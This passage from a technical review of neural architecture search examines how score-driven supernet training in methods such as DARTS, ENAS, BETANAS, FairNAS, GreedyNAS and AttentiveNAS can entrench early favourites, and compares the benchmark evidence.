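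There is also no general proof that the alternation corrects itself. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that ENAS's alternating updates are not guaranteed to converge, and Liu and colleagues knew of no such guarantee for DARTS.

### BETANAS and the "Matthew Effect"

Fang, Wang and Zhong (2019), in *BetaNAS*, described the feedback explicitly and called it the Matthew Effect, after the tendency of those who already have more to gain more. They argue that some operations do well early but poorly when fully trained. A search that alternates between choosing and training gives these operations more training, which keeps them ahead. Better operations may never get enough training to overtake them, and the search then settles on what this report calls a false optimum.

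ProxylessNAS uses the same probabilities to train operations and to score them. BETANAS uses two separate rules. In a layer with M′ operations still in the search, the probability of drawing operation m is:

- for training: 1/M′ if α_m is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise
- for scoring: p_m if α_m is above the threshold, and 0 otherwise.

A high score therefore no longer brings an operation extra training while its rivals remain in the search. BETANAS permanently removes an operation once its α falls below the threshold.

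Fang and colleagues compared ProxylessNAS and BETANAS by plotting the α's and the training frequencies of the operations in two layers. Under ProxylessNAS, one type of 3-by-3 convolution block led early and then received much more training than the other operations. Under BETANAS, all the remaining operations received roughly equal training.

The plots confirm that early scores steered the training in ProxylessNAS, at least in those two layers. They do not show that the favoured block was the wrong choice. Testing that would require training the alternative blocks equally and comparing the results. Fang and colleagues say only that the effect might have reduced performance.

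BETANAS combines equal training with the removal of weak operations, and its final accuracies do not show how much each contributed. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the BETANAS network reached 75.1%, against 74.6% for a ProxylessNAS network that needs a similar amount of computation. In a further test with eight random seeds, all the BETANAS searches found networks of similar accuracy, better than eight random networks.

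### Does permanent removal bring the problem back?

Fang and colleagues remove operations because candidates that share weights interfere with one another. To test this, they trained four small networks on CIFAR-10 separately, then in a supernet with two operations per choice, then in one with four. Each network got a comparable number of training steps each time. The networks were much more accurate with two operations than with four, and their ranking was closer to the one from separate training. But four networks can be ranked in only 24 ways, so the agreement in ranking is weak evidence.

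Removing candidates brings back part of the problem. Like successive halving, BETANAS compares the survivors after equal training, but it may drop a slow starter before that candidate can catch up.

The timing of the first removal can decide the outcome. Suppose a search drops any candidate more than ten points behind the leader. In the earlier example, B is 10.7 points behind A after 5,000 steps each, so a check at that point eliminates it. A first check after 10,000 steps each, when the gap is 9.3 points, would keep B, which eventually overtakes A.

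Fang and colleagues call the alternating methods greedy because these methods abandon architectures that are less competitive early on. The same objection applies to BETANAS if it removes operations too soon. Fang and colleagues reduce this risk by dropping only operations that do much worse than average. But an operation with a small share takes part in fewer scoring steps, so its α has fewer chances to recover before it reaches the threshold. A researcher could measure how often operations are removed too soon by restoring some of them, training them as much as the operations that were kept, and scoring both groups again.

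*Progressive Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) also removes operations in stages. After each stage, it keeps only the operations with the highest learned α's and makes the network deeper. Its main purpose is to bring the search network closer to the depth of the final one. Because the α's come from DARTS-style training, a favourite can gain an advantage within a stage, and removing its competitors then makes that advantage permanent.

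### The collapse to skip connections

The clearest failure was in Dong and Yang's tests of search methods on NAS-Bench-201, where DARTS returned a cell with 54.30% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in every run. Random search averaged 93.70%, and the best architecture in the space had 94.37%.

DARTS chose a skip connection for each of the cell's six connections. Each node therefore adds up copies of earlier nodes, and the cell only multiplies its input by four. The 54.30% accuracy comes from the fixed layers around the cells. In one of two set-ups, ENAS matched DARTS's results on all three datasets, so it almost certainly found an equivalent cell. In the other set-up, ENAS averaged 53.89%.

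Dong later repeated the tests with Liu and other colleagues, using better settings, in *NATS-Bench* (2020). The table compares the CIFAR-10 test accuracies from NAS-Bench-201 and NATS-Bench for the same search space. GDAS is a relative of DARTS that samples operations according to learned probabilities. RSPS is the random search with shared weights that Li and Talwalkar proposed.

| Method | What determines the training | NAS-Bench-201 (%) | NATS-Bench (%) |
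|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS, simpler version | Learned shares | 54.30 | 59.84 |
| DARTS, full version | Learned shares | 54.30 | 65.38 |
| ENAS | Learned sampling | 54.30 | 93.76 |
| GDAS | Learned sampling | 93.51 | 93.23 |
| RSPS | Uniform sampling | 87.66 | 91.05 |
| Random search, no sharing | Equal separate training | 93.70 | 93.86 |

(For the methods with shared weights, the NAS-Bench-201 column gives the set-up that normalises each layer with statistics from the current batch.)

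ENAS improved by almost 40 points after Dong, Liu and colleagues changed several settings, such as giving the supernet the same number of layers and the same batch size as the stand-alone networks. The controller still decided which candidates to train, so score-driven training is not enough by itself to cause the collapse. GDAS also trained its favourites more and came close to random search both times, while RSPS, which sampled uniformly, did worse than GDAS. On this benchmark, searches that trained candidates more evenly did not consistently find better architectures.

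DARTS remained poor, so its preference for skip connections needs a separate explanation. Unequal training could contribute indirectly. A skip connection has no weights, so extra training cannot improve it, but it is useful from the start, when the convolutions still have random weights. If its share grows early, the shares of the convolutions shrink and they learn more slowly. For example, if five operations start at 0.2 each and the skip connection rises to 0.6, the others fall to 0.1 each, which halves the factor that scales their gradients. The skip connection would then stay ahead because the convolutions were undertrained. Dong and Yang saw the simpler version of DARTS drift towards an all-skip cell as the search went on, which fits this account but also others.

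*Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (Zela et al., 2019) offers a different explanation, based on sharp minima. A sharp minimum is a setting of the α's at which the error is low but rises steeply if they change. DARTS makes a large change to the α's at the end of its search, when it keeps the strongest operations and discards the rest. A mixture at a sharp minimum can therefore work well during the search and still produce a poor architecture after this step, even if the operations were trained equally.

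Wang and colleagues (2021) argue that DARTS goes wrong by treating the largest share as a sign of the best operation. In *LESS*, Gandhi, Xu and colleagues (2026) draw the lesson that a well-optimised supernet does not guarantee a reliable choice of architecture. For example, suppose a layer's ideal output is its input plus a small correction. The mixture can give most of its share to the skip connection and leave the correction to a convolution. The shares then describe how the two operations divide the work, not which would do better alone after retraining. The convolution might do better despite its smaller share, because it might learn the whole task and the skip connection cannot learn anything.

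The NATS-Bench results give this explanation some support. ENAS and RSPS finish by sampling complete candidates and comparing their validation accuracy, which Dong, Liu and colleagues consider more robust than taking the largest learned value. But GDAS also takes the largest value and still did well, so that step cannot be the whole problem.

Dong, Liu and colleagues suggest another cause, that DARTS estimates the gradients for its α's badly when it has little data. When they ran the search on CIFAR-100, which supplied more data, DARTS found cells with about 60% accuracy, compared with 15.61% for the all-skip cell and about 71% for random search on the same dataset. Dong and Yang had earlier suspected DARTS's hyperparameters, which Liu and colleagues had chosen for a different search space.

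### How much can unequal training explain?

A supernet can favour skip connections even without unequal training. Gandhi and colleagues used balanced training, but the uncorrected rankings in their development runs still favoured architectures with skip connections or no operation at all. Unequal training is also not sufficient to produce this preference, as the recovery of ENAS shows. In DARTS, it most plausibly prolongs an early preference that has another cause. This effect could account for anything from a small to a large share of the roughly 40 lost points, because no measurement here isolates it.

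By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' uniformly trained supernets favoured a convolution where the best NAS-Bench-201 architectures had a skip connection. Both findings would make sense if skip connections lead early and convolutions catch up under equal training. This is only a hypothesis, because the supernets also differed in other ways.

Experiments that change one part of DARTS at a time could separate the main explanations:

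| Explanation | Experiment | Expected result if it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal training | Divide each operation's weight gradient by its share | The convolutions catch up and the collapse becomes rarer |
| Misread shares | Keep the trained supernet, but choose by testing complete candidates | The same weights yield a better architecture |
| Sharp minima | Equalise the weight updates and measure accuracy before and after discarding operations | Accuracy still drops most where the minimum is sharpest |

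Stopping the search early would not distinguish between the two explanations, because it could avoid a sharp minimum but would also leave less time for differences in training to build up.

The most direct test for a false optimum would be to take a supernet that has already collapsed, freeze its α's, train all the convolutions equally for a while, and then let the α's change again. If the α's shifted back towards the convolutions, the skip connections had been favoured because the convolutions were undertrained. If the α's stayed where they were, unequal training would be a less likely cause, although the convolutions might still be ill-suited to a network that had adapted to skip connections.

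### What practice followed

One response was to call for better baselines. Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, recommend comparing every new method with both random sampling and random search. Random sampling gives the average quality of architectures in the search space, while random search evaluates a series of random candidates and keeps the best. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019) shows that randomly chosen architectures did extremely well in the DARTS search space, and that how a model was trained affected accuracy more than its specific architecture. A good final score in that space is therefore weak evidence that the search chose well.

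These baselines would have revealed the collapse on NAS-Bench-201 immediately, even without a table of all 15,625 results. They are less useful for detecting a moderately wrong choice, because a false optimum can still be better than average. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) still recommends random search as a baseline, while noting that some studies found it weak in large search spaces.

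Researchers also paid more attention to the supernet itself. By 2021, Yu and colleagues had reported that simple random search matched more complex methods if the supernet had suitable training settings. They chose which candidates to train at random, regardless of their scores. Random search could therefore often achieve the gains that earlier papers had credited to a learned chooser.

Some later methods separated the two tasks, training all the candidates evenly before choosing among them. But *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still presents the older design, in which DARTS alternates between updating architecture parameters and model weights, then selects the operation with the highest weight on each connection.

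## FairNAS and uniform sampling: giving every candidate equal training

A search can avoid giving early favourites extra training by training the whole supernet before comparing any candidates. During training, it picks candidates without regard to their scores. *Single Path One-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Uniform Sampling* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a widely used version of this design. FairNAS, from the same year, replaces its random picks with a rule that gives every operation exactly the same number of updates. Both methods prevent scores from affecting training, but how equal the training is depends on what one counts.

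### Single Path One-Shot: train first, search later

Guo and colleagues argue that when a search learns its preferences during training, the uneven training makes its candidates "non-comparable". Single Path One-Shot therefore separates the work into two stages:

1. For each batch of training data, the program picks one operation in every layer at random and updates only the weights on that path. The probabilities never change.
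2. The program freezes the weights and looks for the candidate with the highest validation accuracy. An evolutionary algorithm scores 50 candidates per round for 20 rounds. It builds each new group from the ten best candidates so far, by crossing two of them or by changing some of one candidate's operations.

In symbols, the two stages are

W* = argmin_W E[L_train(a, W)]

a* = argmax_a Acc_val(a, W*),

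where L_train is the training loss and the average E runs over candidates a from a fixed distribution. The second line depends on the first, but the first does not depend on the second. This cuts the link from scores to training that ENAS and DARTS have.

The evolutionary stage still concentrates on the leaders and their descendants, but this cannot improve their scores because scoring a candidate changes no weights. The program recomputes some normalisation statistics from 20,000 training images before each scoring, but it does so for every candidate. A researcher can also reuse the frozen supernet to repeat the second stage with a different speed limit, without any new training.

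Selection noise and sharing bias remain. Guo and colleagues concede that there is no theoretical reason a fixed distribution should be inherently better than a learned one. They suspect that their method did better because existing techniques are inadequate for learning the weights and the preferences together.

### FairNAS: one update each per round

Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *FairNAS*, argue that uniform sampling is fair only on average. They call this expectation fairness. If a layer has m operations and training lasts n steps, the number of updates that each operation receives has

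mean n/m and variance n(m − 1)/m².

With 4 operations and 10,000 steps, each operation gets 2,500 updates on average, with a standard deviation of about 43. The most-trained operation typically gets about 100 more updates than the least-trained one. The chance that all four get exactly 2,500 is about one in a million, and Chu and colleagues prove that this chance approaches zero as training continues.

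Their stricter rule, strict fairness, requires the counts to be equal after every round. For each batch, the program shuffles the operations in every layer and builds m candidates from the shuffled lists. Suppose there are two layers with four operations each, and the shuffled orders are 3, 1, 4, 2 and 2, 4, 1, 3. The four candidates are (3, 2), (1, 4), (4, 1) and (2, 3), and every operation appears in exactly one of them. The program computes the gradients of all four on the same batch, adds them and updates the weights once. Updating once also removes the effect of order, because no candidate in the round starts from weights that another has just changed.

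The correction to the counts is small. Chu and colleagues point out that the variance under uniform sampling grows with n, but the standard deviation shrinks as a share of the mean, to √((m − 1)/n). With four operations, it is 17% after 100 steps, 1.7% after 10,000 and 0.17% after a million. Suppose candidates A and B from the earlier example were two of four options in a single layer, and the supernet trained for 100,000 uniform steps. Each would receive 25,000 updates on average, with a standard deviation of 137. If B fell short by that amount, it would lose about 0.1 points, whereas A's lead at that stage is 1.9. Unevenness of this size could swap the ranking of two nearly equal candidates, but it is far smaller than the fourfold differences that a learned controller can produce.

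Any large benefit of FairNAS therefore probably comes from something else, perhaps from averaging the gradients of several candidates, which makes each update less erratic. Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) report a result that fits this explanation in *Subnet-Aware Dynamic Supernet Training for Neural Architecture Search*. They removed momentum, which smooths updates by carrying over part of the previous ones. On NAS-Bench-201, Kendall's tau between supernet and stand-alone rankings fell from 0.75 to 0.62 with uniform sampling, but only from 0.77 to 0.74 with FairNAS. They attribute the difference to FairNAS's averaging, which does some of the same smoothing.

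Even strict fairness equalises training only across operations, so complete candidates can still receive unequal training. The supernet that Chu and colleagues used to test rankings has 16 layers with six operations each, which gives about 2.8 trillion candidates. They trained it for 150 epochs, or roughly 720,000 rounds of six candidates each, so they directly trained at most 4.3 million candidates. The rest received training only through the parts they share with those candidates.

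### How well FairNAS ranks candidates

Chu and colleagues trained 13 models from scratch on ImageNet and compared their ranking with the rankings from several supernets. FairNAS reached a tau of 0.949, against 0.615 for their version of Single Path One-Shot. With 13 models there are 78 pairs, so FairNAS had two in the wrong order and Single Path One-Shot had 15. Two controls that made six passes through a single random path before each update had 20 pairs in the wrong order, so extra computation per update does not explain the result.

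However, the choice of models probably favoured FairNAS, because the 13 models came from the frontier of a search that its supernet apparently guided. On such a frontier, larger models generally have higher supernet scores, since otherwise a smaller model with an equal or better score would have displaced them. If larger models are also better after full training, the FairNAS supernet will rank most of them correctly almost automatically. The other supernets did not have this advantage. A random sample of candidates would have been a fairer test.

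In another test, Chu and colleagues changed only the supernet training method, keeping the same search stage and a limit of 400 million multiply-adds per network. The best network had 75.3% accuracy with FairNAS, 74.6% with Single Path One-Shot and 74.0% with an older method that does not meet even expectation fairness. Each figure comes from one network.

Yu and colleagues later adapted FairNAS to cells whose connections also vary, which multiplied the training time by the number of operations. The ranking improved on NAS-Bench-101 and got slightly worse on NAS-Bench-201. The selected architectures were less accurate on NAS-Bench-101 and more accurate on NAS-Bench-201, but these differences were within the variation among three runs.

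*Improve Ranking Correlation of Super-net through Training Scheme* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an entry to a public competition, reports that FairNAS did clearly worse than uniform sampling. The task was to choose the number of blocks in each stage of an image classifier and the number of channels in each layer. The correlation with stand-alone accuracy was 0.42 with fair sampling and 0.61 with uniform sampling. The entrants suspected that they had misapplied FairNAS, because it requires every layer to have the same number of options and this search space did not meet that requirement. For such spaces, Chu and colleagues suggest padding the shorter lists with extra copies of randomly chosen options, which they describe as only approximately fair.

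In this search space, training every option equally also trains some weights more than others, because the options share weights. A layer can have 70%, 75% and so on up to 100% of its full width, and a narrower version uses a subset of a wider version's channels. If each of the seven widths is trained for one step, the first 70% of the channels get seven updates and the last 5% get one.

The table adds results from *Debiased One-shot NAS via Density-aware Sampling* (Javan Roshtkhari, Toews and Pedersoli, 2026), which uses FairNAS as a baseline for its own method. NAS-Bench-Macro is a benchmark of 6,561 networks with eight layers and three options per layer. In the Pooling benchmark, candidates differ only in where they reduce the image resolution, and they share all their weights.

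| Comparison | Search space | Uniform | FairNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | 16 layers, ImageNet | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Yu and colleagues (sparse tau) | NAS-Bench-101 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Yu and colleagues (sparse tau) | NAS-Bench-201 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues (Pearson correlation) | Depths and widths | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Jeon and colleagues | NAS-Bench-201 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Javan Roshtkhari and colleagues | NAS-Bench-201 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
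| Javan Roshtkhari and colleagues | NAS-Bench-Macro | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Javan Roshtkhari and colleagues | Pooling | 0.16 | 0.21 |

(Entries without a note are Kendall's tau.)

Two groups measured ordinary tau for uniform sampling on NAS-Bench-201 and got 0.42 and 0.75. These results differ by much more than uniform sampling and FairNAS did in either group's tests, so other training settings seem to matter more than giving every candidate exactly equal training. A better ranking also did not guarantee a better choice of architecture. In tests by Jeon and colleagues, FairNAS had a slightly higher tau than uniform sampling, but searching with it found architectures with 92.13% accuracy, compared with 93.12% for uniform sampling.

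### Uniform over what?

A sampler draws descriptions of architectures, and several descriptions can stand for the same network. For example, if nothing reaches the second node in a NAS-Bench-201 cell, the operations on that node's two outgoing connections have no input, so all 25 combinations of them give practically the same network. A sampler that is uniform over descriptions picks this network 25 times as often as a network with a single description.

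Yu and colleagues found strong oversampling of this kind on NAS-Bench-101, but correcting it did not help. When they sampled every distinct architecture with equal probability, sparse Kendall-tau fell from 0.17 to 0.13 on NAS-Bench-101 and from 0.75 to 0.71 on NAS-Bench-201.

By default, Guo and colleagues also modified uniform sampling. They first chose a range for the amount of computation at random, then drew candidates until one fell within it. Most random candidates need a middling amount of computation, so this method gives more training to those that need very little or a great deal. Guo and colleagues found it slightly better than plain uniform sampling, and it suits a search that has to supply models at several speeds.

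### Drawing the mix first

The same problem is far more extreme in Super Apriel, where each of 48 layers uses one of four mechanisms. Under what Ostapenko and colleagues call local sampling, the program draws each layer's mechanism independently, with probability 1/4. Every complete placement is then equally likely, but the overall mixes are not. There are

48! / (12!)⁴ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶

placements with 12 layers of each type, and only one with full attention in all 48. The balanced mix is therefore about 10²⁶ times as likely as the all-attention placement.

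In global sampling, the program first picks a mix at random from the C(51, 3) = 20,825 ways to divide 48 layers among four types. It then picks a random placement with that mix. The table shows how often some events occur under each rule.

| Event | Local sampling | Global sampling |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 layers use full attention | 1 in 7.9 × 10²⁸ steps | 1 in 20,825 |
| 12 layers of each type | 1 in 336 | 1 in 20,825 |
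| At least 24 layers use full attention | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 7 |
| At least 33 layers use Gated DeltaNet, the cheapest mechanism | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 26 |

The last row matters in practice because the fastest placement that Ostapenko and colleagues recommend has 33 Gated DeltaNet layers, and local sampling would almost never train a mix like that.

Both rules satisfy expectation fairness, since each mechanism in each layer gets a quarter of the updates on average. They differ in which mechanisms train together. If one layer uses full attention, the chance that another given layer does too is 0.25 under local sampling and 0.40 under global sampling. Global sampling is equivalent to drawing a ball for each layer from an urn that starts with one ball per mechanism, and returning each ball with another of the same type. If the first ball drawn is full attention, two of the five balls then in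 the urn are full attention, which gives the 0.40.

Whether this affects the trained weights depends on how strongly the layers interact. Ostapenko and colleagues reason that if every mechanism closely imitates the original attention layer, each layer receives nearly the same input whichever mechanisms the other layers use, so both rules lead to the same weights. If the imitations are poorer, a layer has to adapt to its neighbours, and the rules can lead to different weights.

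They compared the two on the 15-billion-parameter model after 40 billion tokens of further training. Global sampling gave higher accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics problems, both for the all-attention placement and for one the search had chosen for a 7.5-fold speedup. They also scored 600 placements with each set of weights, using the probability each placement gave to worked solutions. Global sampling did better over most of the range.

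The comparison of 600 placements is weaker evidence than the accuracy results because each set of weights was tested on different text. For each version of the model, the test text was solutions generated with the all-attention placement, so a version that generates more predictable solutions could score higher without being better at mathematics. Both comparisons also measure the quality of the placements, not whether the supernet ranks them correctly. Global sampling may produce better models, but these results do not show that it reduces the risk of picking the wrong placement.

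### Similar candidates train one another

Even if every candidate gets the same number of turns, some benefit more from the turns of others. Javan Roshtkhari and colleagues measure this by the cosine similarity of two candidates' gradients, the directions in which training would move their shared weights. If the similarity is close to 1, a step for one candidate helps the other almost as much. At 0 the step has little effect on the other candidate, and below 0 it harms it. Candidates with many similar neighbours therefore get more effective training than isolated ones.

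Suppose candidates P and Q have a similarity of 0.9, and a third, R, has a similarity of 0 to both. Uniform sampling gives each of them 100 of 300 steps. P and Q then each benefit from roughly 190 steps, while R benefits from only 100. To even this out, R would need about 146 of the 300 steps, and P and Q about 77 each.

The proposed remedy, density-aware sampling, gives isolated candidates more turns. In a small search space, it works as follows:

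1. Train the supernet with uniform sampling for a short warm-up.
2. For each candidate a, calculate d(a), its average distance from all the others, where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity.
3. Continue training, and draw each candidate with probability proportional to exp(d(a)/τ).

Here τ is a temperature, unrelated to Kendall's tau, that sets the strength of the correction. A very high τ restores uniform sampling. In large spaces, the program compares each candidate with a limited set of typical examples, about 100 in the main NAS-Bench-201 test. It draws candidates uniformly but skips those in crowded regions more often. By default it compares the candidates' outputs instead of their gradients, which takes less compute and gave similar density estimates.

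This training is deliberately unequal, but it does not bring back the Matthew effect, because a candidate gets no extra turns for scoring well.

Javan Roshtkhari and colleagues have direct evidence of the bias on the Pooling benchmark. After uniform training, candidates in crowded regions tended to score higher in the supernet, but their accuracy after separate training had little relation to crowding. Density-aware sampling removed much of this pattern. It also improved the agreement with stand-alone rankings in every benchmark:

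| Kendall's tau | Uniform | FairNAS | Density-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| NAS-Bench-Macro | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-100 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

On ImageNet, with an evolutionary search over a larger space, the resulting networks reached 75.1% accuracy, compared with 73.5% for uniform sampling and 73.7% for FairNAS.

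The choice of distance also matters. Javan Roshtkhari and colleagues tried a version that counts the layers in which two candidates differ, and it performed worst. This is to be expected on NAS-Bench-Macro, because the benchmark contains every combination of options. Under this measure, all candidates have the same average distance from the others, so the method reduces to uniform sampling. It found a network with 92.02% accuracy there, compared with 92.09% for uniform sampling.

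On NAS-Bench-201, density-aware sampling found CIFAR-10 architectures with 91.63% accuracy, compared with 84.02% for uniform sampling in the same experiments. But Jeon and colleagues reached 93.12% with uniform sampling on the same benchmark, so the baseline was weak, and the correction might add less to a well-tuned supernet. The temperature also needs care, because too low a value makes the sampling favour isolated candidates. Javan Roshtkhari and colleagues compared temperatures by how closely the supernet's scores followed those of separately trained models, which most searches do not have.

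### Larger candidates may need more training

Equal effective training would still not make all candidates equally ready for comparison, because some take longer to learn. Jeon and colleagues argue that this puts candidates with many parameters at a disadvantage in a supernet. To correct for this, they lower the learning rate more slowly for large candidates. They also keep separate momentum for groups of similar candidates, so that unrelated updates interfere less. Together, the two changes raised Kendall's tau on NAS-Bench-201 from 0.75 to 0.81 with uniform sampling, and from 0.77 to 0.83 with FairNAS.

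They also tested training large candidates more often, by drawing candidates in proportion to their size. With separate momentum already in place, this raised tau from 0.77 to 0.78 for Single Path One-Shot and from 0.78 to 0.81 for FairNAS. Unequal training can therefore give a better prediction of the final order than equal training.

However, a search cannot identify in advance which candidates learn slowly but would perform well with more training. Size is only a rough guide, and a rule that favours large candidates will overrate those that are large but no better.

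### What a uniformly trained control guarantees

To check whether targeted training has produced a false optimum, researchers can train a second copy of the supernet uniformly and compare the rankings. Ostapenko and colleagues use uniform sampling as this kind of control. Earlier scores can't influence a candidate's rank in the control, so a candidate that leads after targeted training but not after an equally long uniform run may be a false optimum.

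The uniformly trained control can also be wrong, as Zhang and colleagues' supernets were in one search space. If targeted and uniform training produce the same winner, they may have the same bias towards candidates that learn quickly or happen to suit the shared weights.

A control is also least reliable for the candidates it rarely samples. Suppose targeted training greatly improves a placement with 33 Gated DeltaNet layers, and the control uses local sampling. Some of the placement's advantage over the control may exist because the control was rarely trained on such mixes. A second control with global sampling would help show how much.

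Researchers should report what their sampling rule makes equal and how often the control trained candidates similar to the suspected winner. If the claim is about the configuration itself, they also need to train a shortlist of candidates separately, including those ranked highest in the control.

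## GreedyNAS and AttentiveNAS: concentrating training on purpose

Uniform sampling prevents early scores from influencing the training, but nearly all its updates train candidates that nobody will use. *GreedyNAS* (You, Huang and colleagues, 2020) argues that this wastes most of the budget. Its image-classification supernet has 21 blocks with seven options each, which gives 7²¹ candidates (about 5.6 × 10¹⁷). A uniform run of 120 epochs makes about 144,000 updates, so it directly trains at most about one candidate in four trillion.

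Training poor candidates can also do harm, because it updates weights that good candidates use. Candidates can differ greatly in accuracy. In one supernet that You and colleagues cite, MobileNetV2, a standard design, reached 72.0%, while a candidate made up almost entirely of skip connections reached 24.1%. A search only has to find a few of the best candidates, so it doesn't need to rank the poor ones accurately. GreedyNAS therefore tries to identify poor candidates early and stop training them.

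### How GreedyNAS chooses what to train

The training works as follows:

1. Train the supernet uniformly for 10,000 steps.
2. Draw ten candidates. Each comes from a pool of good candidates with probability ε, and otherwise from the whole search space.
3. Score all ten by their loss on 1,000 validation images.
4. Train the five with the lowest loss, each on its own batch, and reject the rest.
5. Add these five to the pool, which keeps the 1,000 candidates with the lowest losses.
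6. Repeat from step 2, gradually raising ε from 0 to 0.8, until the pool almost stops changing.

An evolutionary algorithm then scores 1,000 candidates, starting from the best in the pool. You and colleagues retrain the winner from scratch.

GreedyNAS justifies keeping five out of ten candidates with a short calculation. If 60% of all candidates are good, at least five of ten random draws will be good with a probability of 83%. If half the draws come from a pool of good candidates, the probability rises to 99%. But "good" here means scoring well in the current supernet, so the calculation does not cover candidates that would do well only after more training.

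The pool can make training very uneven. Suppose every candidate in the pool uses the same operation in one block. When ε is 0.8, that operation appears in 83% of draws, and each of the other six in about 3%. Rejecting the five worst candidates can widen the gap.

The random draws offer less protection than they seem to, because scoring a candidate does not train it. Suppose candidate B from the earlier example, which starts slowly but has the higher limit, keeps being drawn at random. It scores 51.1 each time, loses to pool members that resemble A, and gets no training. B can improve only through weights it shares with the favourites.

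### What the GreedyNAS experiments tested

GreedyNAS compares its method with uniform sampling using equal amounts of compute. It measures compute in training images and counts each image used only for scoring as 0.3 of a training image. The table gives ImageNet accuracies after retraining for two ways of searching the finished supernet.

| Supernet training | Cost (million images) | Evolutionary search (%) | Random search (%) |
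|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, full length | 147.6 | 74.50 | 74.07 |
| Uniform, reduced | 89.8 | 74.17 | 73.88 |
| GreedyNAS | 89.7 | 74.85 | 74.22 |

With equal compute, GreedyNAS was 0.68 points better with the evolutionary search, but part of this gain came from starting that search in the pool. With random search, which tests the supernet more directly, the advantage was 0.34 points. Each figure comes from a single network.

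Removing parts of the method showed a similar pattern. A search with neither the filter (steps 3 and 4) nor the pool found a network with 74.31% accuracy. The filter alone raised this to 74.59%, the pool alone to 74.48%, and both together to 74.89%. Using both but starting the evolutionary search at random gave 74.71%.

The ranking test used 1,000 random candidates, practically none of which would have been in the pool. Shan You and colleagues ranked them by loss on 1,000 validation images and again by accuracy on all 50,000, and used the same supernet for both rankings. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.96 for the greedy supernet, 0.85 for a uniform one and 0.11 for an untrained one. A thousand images were therefore enough to reproduce the greedy supernet's own ranking, but the test does not show that this ranking was right.

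GreedyNAS takes the higher tau as a sign that the greedy supernet distinguishes better between good and weak candidates. Unequal training could also raise tau. If it widens the gap between favoured and neglected candidates, fewer images are enough to tell them apart, whether or not the favoured ones are better architectures.

GreedyNAS also retrained 30 of the 1,000 candidates that the evolutionary search had scored in the greedy supernet, and 30 of the 1,000 scored in the uniform one. The greedy group was more accurate on average, so targeted training led the search to better networks. But the comparison could not reveal a good candidate that both searches had missed.

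*GreedyNASv2* (Huang, You and colleagues, 2021) provides stronger evidence from NAS-Bench-Macro, where the stand-alone accuracy of all 6,561 networks is known. For the top 10% of networks, tau between supernet and stand-alone rankings was 0.24 with uniform sampling and 0.42 with GreedyNAS. The mean rank of the networks trained was in the top 18.1% with GreedyNAS and the top 50.6% with uniform sampling, so early scores did steer training towards good networks on this benchmark. But the benchmark is small enough that a pool of 1,000 could hold 15% of it, which makes it an easy case for the method.

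Huang and colleagues expect the pool to miss many of the best candidates in larger search spaces, so GreedyNASv2 replaces it with a classifier that learns to recognise weak candidates. Every five epochs, the program scores a fresh random group and retrains the classifier with the worst as examples. The share of candidates it classifies as weak rises from 50% to 99% during training. The program also merges operations that the classifier treats as similar, and does not restore the ones it drops.

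The benefit grew with the search space:

| Number of candidates | Uniform (%) | GreedyNAS (%) | GreedyNASv2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²³ | 76.8 | 77.1 | 77.3 |
| 7 × 10²⁵ | 76.6 | 76.8 | 77.4 |
| 6 × 10²⁷ | 75.5 | 76.5 | 77.5 |

Each larger space contains all the networks in the smaller ones, so its best network cannot be worse. Yet as the space grew, the uniform search returned networks with lower ImageNet accuracy after retraining, as expected from the efficiency argument.

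### AttentiveNAS: training the best or the worst

*AttentiveNAS* (Wang, Li and colleagues) uses targeted training to produce image classifiers for many devices from one supernet, ranging from 203 to 1,939 million operations per image. These models run with their supernet weights, without retraining, so the extra training a leading architecture receives carries over to the deployed model. Another architecture might still have been better with the same training.

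At each step, the program trains the smallest and the largest network, plus two others. To choose each of these two, it picks a level of computation at random, draws k candidates at that level and estimates their performance. Wang, Li and colleagues compared two rules:

- BestUp trains the candidate with the best estimate.
- WorstUp trains the candidate with the worst estimate.

The estimate is either the loss on the current training batch, with k = 3, or the output of an accuracy predictor, with k = 50. In a third version, the program uses the predictor to pick the best or worst of a million candidates in advance and trains only those.

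The better rule depended on the size of the network. At about 200 million operations, WorstUp with k = 50 beat uniform sampling by around 0.3 points. Above 400 million, BestUp with k = 50 did better than both. With lists fixed in advance, WorstUp consistently beat BestUp among networks of 200 to 300 million operations. BestUp with k = 3 gave the best results overall, which Wang, Li and colleagues attribute to its balance between exploring new candidates and improving known ones. All versions trained for 360 epochs, although those that compare losses need some extra computation at each step.

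BestUp gives the leading candidates extra training, so their higher scores are weak evidence that they were the right choice. WorstUp gives the extra training to the worst candidates, yet the best small networks still scored higher than under uniform sampling, so extra training for the leaders cannot explain that gain. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the worst candidates use the least-trained weights in the supernet, and that improving these weights also helps the leaders that share them.

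A rise in the leaders' scores under BestUp therefore does not confirm the early ranking, because WorstUp, the opposite rule, can raise them too. Staying ahead under WorstUp is a stricter test, since the extra training goes to weaker rivals. It still misses some false optima, because a slow starter in the middle of the ranking is rarely the worst of 50 candidates and so gets little extra training from either rule. Comparing the architectures that lead under BestUp, WorstUp and uniform sampling would show how much the choice depends on the training rule.

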